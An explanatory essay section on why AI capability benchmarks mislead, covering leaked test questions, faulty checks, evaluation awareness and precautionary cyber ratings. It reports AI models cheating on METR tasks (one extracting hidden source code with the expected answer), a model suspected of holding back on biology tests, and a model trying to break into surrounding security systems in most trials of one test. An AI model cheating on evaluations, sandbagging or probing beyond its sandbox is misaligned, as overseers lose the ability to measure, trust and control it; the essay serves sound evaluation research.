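### Leaked questions and faulty answers

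SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix for each one, and the fix has to pass automatic checks that the model can't see. Developers regularly reported their new models' scores at launch. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting them.

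OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the problems. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. The problems come from public code that many developers use for training, so models could memorize them without anyone trying to cheat.

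Leaked answers inflate scores, but the audit also found faults that lower them. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious faults, such as checks that rejected correct solutions. One check required a specific function name that was not in the problem description.

It is hard to calculate the combined effect of the two errors. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, for a score of 80 percent, and that 31 of these are among the 82 faulty ones. (GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case with the help of release notes it remembered.) On the other 418 problems the model's score is 88 percent, so the faulty problems made it look less capable. But it may have remembered some of those answers too, and OpenAI doesn't estimate how many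 points memory adds.

Researchers can measure the effect of memorization by writing new questions of the same kind. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) describes a 2024 study that did this for a well-known set of school maths problems and found accuracy gaps of up to 8 percent between the old and new questions.

### Training for the score

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that models near the top of public rankings tend to win more commercial users, which gives developers a reason to train on the test questions. Developers can also get much of the benefit by training on similar questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports the suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench problems.

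Repeated testing can inflate a score even if no test questions leaked into the training data, a problem that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls adaptive overfitting. Suppose a team builds 50 versions of a model, each with a long-run accuracy of 70 percent, and gives them all the same 500-question test. If luck varies independently between versions, the best one will score almost 75 percent. Reporting that score would overstate the version's ability by nearly 5 points.

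Developers can have a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score in hacking can delay a model's release, while one in coding helps to sell it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses the term "sandbagging" for a developer's deliberate understatement of what a model can do, for example to avoid safety regulation. Having a motive doesn't mean that any developer has done this, and OpenAI's decision to put GPT-6 Astra in its highest cyber category is evidence against sandbagging in that case.

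### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in the internal activity of six models. In every one, a simple classifier using that activity would pick out the test prompt from a pair of one test and one ordinary prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This shows that the models contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that they act on it.

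Other studies count how often models say they are being tested, and the results depend on whether the models are asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) for two Anthropic models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being in a test fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness fell by about four fifths. The 45.5 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test.

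Evaluation awareness is most troubling for tests of how a model chooses to behave. The same paper cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In a test of ability, awareness can't add to a model's skills, though the model might hide some of them.

The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back when OpenAI tested its knowledge of biology. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and the new model did slightly worse on some of the company's biology tests. One outside group found large improvements, while another found both gains and losses. Holding back would explain the disagreement, but so would the differences between the groups' tests.

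Evaluators can look for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing so. METR also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances. Reviewing written reasoning works only as long as it reflects what the model is doing.

### Models that exploit the scoring

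METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose "50% time horizon" METR puts at 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means the model should succeed at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though the model may finish them much faster.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in this way and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

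| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the estimate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success within the rules |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in attempts without detected cheating |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Getting a passing result by any means |

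Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in three attempts, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so it isn't a neutral choice. The upper end of METR's interval, 11,400 hours, is almost six years of full-time work.

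Changing the scoring rule can raise the model's estimated time horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, and at that pace the same increase would take about a year and a half. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It used other test results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

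Whether cheating on a test should count as failure depends on the warning. If the warning is that a model can do a software engineer's job, cheating should count as failure, because an employer wants working software. But if the warning is about hacking, finding a way around the rules may be part of the dangerous ability, and counting it as failure could hide the danger.

Measurements of long tasks would be uncertain even without cheating. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test take a person 16 hours or more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Equal jumps on METR's chart can therefore reflect very different gains in ability.

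### Why the bias has no fixed direction

| Source of error | Effect on measured ability |
|---|---|
| Test questions leak into training | Too high |
| A developer trains for a public ranking | Too high |
| Checks reject correct answers | Too low |
| A developer or the model holds back | Too low |
| The model cheats | Too high if it counts as success, possibly too low if it counts as failure |
| The software around the model suits it badly | Too low |
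| A simulated target lacks real defences | Too high |

The software around a model can greatly affect its test score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with software tailored to OpenAI's models and 62.7 percent with the test's neutral software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The neutral score is better for comparing models from different companies, but warnings are usually about what a model can do with the right tools, and the higher score is a better measure of that.

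High scores may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show the same gap between scores and real research work, and that it is growing. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon replace researchers, but a weaker reason to dismiss warnings about hacking, because hacking, like a test, often has a clear goal and shows at once whether an attempt has worked.

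These errors change how much a test result should count. In the earlier regulator example, a negative result from a good test lowered the estimated chance of a dangerous ability from 80 to 31 percent. If models sometimes hold back and the test detects only 60 percent of real cases instead of 90, a negative result lowers the estimate only to 64 percent. If leaked answers instead raise the false positive rate from 10 to 50 percent, a positive result raises the estimate to 88 percent rather than 97. A record based on such tests could therefore make the people who gave warnings look better or worse than they were, depending on which errors are more common.

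### How well the countermeasures have held

The usual remedy for leaked questions is to write new ones and keep them private. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was worried about leaks, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Those two are especially strong evidence because Astra can't have learned them from published reports. However, outsiders can't check a private test's questions or repeat the test.

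New tests can also become too easy quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The test distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models, but it can reveal little about whether the next model is stronger than they are.

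Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes other limits of the result. Automatic defences were running, but no person or AI was responding to the attack, and some Windows protections were off. An error in the network's set-up also let the models skip a step. But better tools, a larger budget or human help might have made the models even more successful.

METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI. METR's researchers graded the designs and judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A task like this has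 no answer key to leak, but it requires expert graders, who are slow and may disagree.

Outside evaluators remove one conflict of interest, but they still depend on developers for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Mother Jones contrasts such arrangements with the much stricter independence of bank examiners.

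Evaluators test a model with its safeguards switched off to separate what it can do from the risk it poses to the public. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) did this for Zero Energy and states that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. This countermeasure has held up better than the others because it stops a developer from presenting a well-guarded model as a harmless one, but it doesn't prevent leaks, cheating or holding back.

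The safeguards then need their own tests. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A high refusal rate alone therefore doesn't make a dangerous model safe. OpenAI also has other safeguards, so this calculation isn't an estimate of the real risk.

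### Testing an old model again

Researchers can give a stored AI model a new test years later, but they can't return Thailand to 1996 to see what would have happened under a different policy. Questions written after the model's training ended can't have leaked into that training, so a later test may be less contaminated than the original.

Later tests can help to score a decision not to raise an alarm. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cyber, one level below Critical. In the later tests, the model did much worse than Astra on the new ExploitBench questions and never broke into Zero Energy. These results support the lower rating, though failure under one set-up doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability.

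Developers can also rerun an incident with different safeguards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, the company concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. No finance ministry could do this kind of counterfactual scoring. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards and gave no figures to support its conclusion.

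It also built a new test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. A retest can compare the two models under the same conditions but can't by itself show which explanation is right.

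Retesting works only if the developer keeps the old model and gives evaluators access to it. Newer tools may also make the model look more capable than it was when the warning came out. A scorer should therefore test it with the tools available then, and separately with better ones if the warning was about what people might eventually do with the model. These tests measure only the model's ability, so they can't show how much harm it would have caused at the time.

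### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

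The rating took effect before anyone had shown that Astra had the ability. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary". The company didn't say it believed Astra met the threshold until 1 September, after more tests.

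The September statement is a claim that Astra has an ability, so outsiders can score it. In the Zero Energy simulation, GPT-6 Astra received only a goal and found its own way into a well-defended network. This supports the claim but can't fully confirm it, because the simulation had no active defenders. The August rating, like OpenAI's precautionary ratings in biology, was not a claim that the model had the ability, so it shouldn't count as a forecast. It therefore shouldn't be scored as a hit because it was later confirmed, or have been scored as a false alarm if the result had been negative.

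Suppose a developer issues 20 such ratings, and the average chance that the model has the ability is 25 percent. We would expect later tests to confirm about five. If the ratings were scored as forecasts, the other 15 would count as false alarms, a share of 75 percent, even if every precaution was sensible given what the developer knew.

A scorer can instead judge the decision to add safeguards by asking whether the evidence at the time justified their cost and whether the developer then ran tests that could settle the model's rating. OpenAI ran such tests for Astra within four weeks. If a developer leaves a rating open for years, outsiders can't learn whether its caution was well judged.

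A rise in the number of these ratings also doesn't necessarily mean that models are becoming more dangerous. If even a fairly safe model can pass a developer's hardest test, a high score no longer distinguishes that model from a dangerous one, and the developer can't rule out the danger until it has a harder test.
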